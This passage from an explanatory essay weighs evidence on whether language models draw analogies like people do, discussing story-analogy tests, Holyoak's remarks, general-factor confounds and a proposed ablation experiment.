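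Earlier tests with such stories had found that language models did as well as people when analogous stories were also alike on the surface, but often did worse than chance when they weren't. This could happen if the wrong answer shared the original story's topic, because a model that relied on surface similarity would then be wrong more often than one that guessed. People's memories are also biased toward surface similarity. Stronger models have appeared since all of these studies, so the errors of the systems tested don't establish limits on what AI can do.

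The same caution applies to Holyoak's remark in February 2025 that no AI had yet shown the "initial analogical spark" of noticing, unprompted, that a known case could help with a new problem. Even if that was true of the models he knew, it wouldn't show that they couldn't draw analogies, since most of Gick and Holyoak's students didn't notice the analogy unprompted either.

### Why good scores don't make analogy the foundation

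A language model that solves analogies can usually also translate, write code and answer questions about history. This does not show that the other abilities come from analogy, because all of them come from the same training, and larger models with more data tend to improve at many things at once. Human intelligence tests raise the same problem, since a general factor could explain why people who do well on analogies also tend to do well on other tests.

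If anything, the simplest reading of these models is that analogy is a product of something more general. Musker and colleagues argue that if analogy can emerge in a general-purpose network trained to predict text, theories that propose innate machinery specifically for analogy need stronger evidence. Holyoak doubts that the models tell us much about how analogy evolved. Human writing is full of analogies and metaphors, so a model that predicts it well probably has to learn their structure. There is no reason to think the same network would draw analogies if it weren't trained on human writing.

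If, as Hinton's view suggests, choosing each word already involves analogies with everything the model has learned, then prediction may rest on analogy after all. But good scores on analogy problems can't establish this, because they measure what the model answers, not how it predicts ordinary text.

In a model, researchers could run a test that would be impossible in people: identify the parts of the network that it relies on to match relations between situations, disable them, and see what else it can no longer do. If the network failed at analogies but still wrote grammatical sentences, recalled facts and did arithmetic, those abilities wouldn't depend on matching relations, at least in that network. If it lost all of these abilities together, the researchers would have to check that they hadn't damaged something every task uses, such as the ability to keep track of which word is which.
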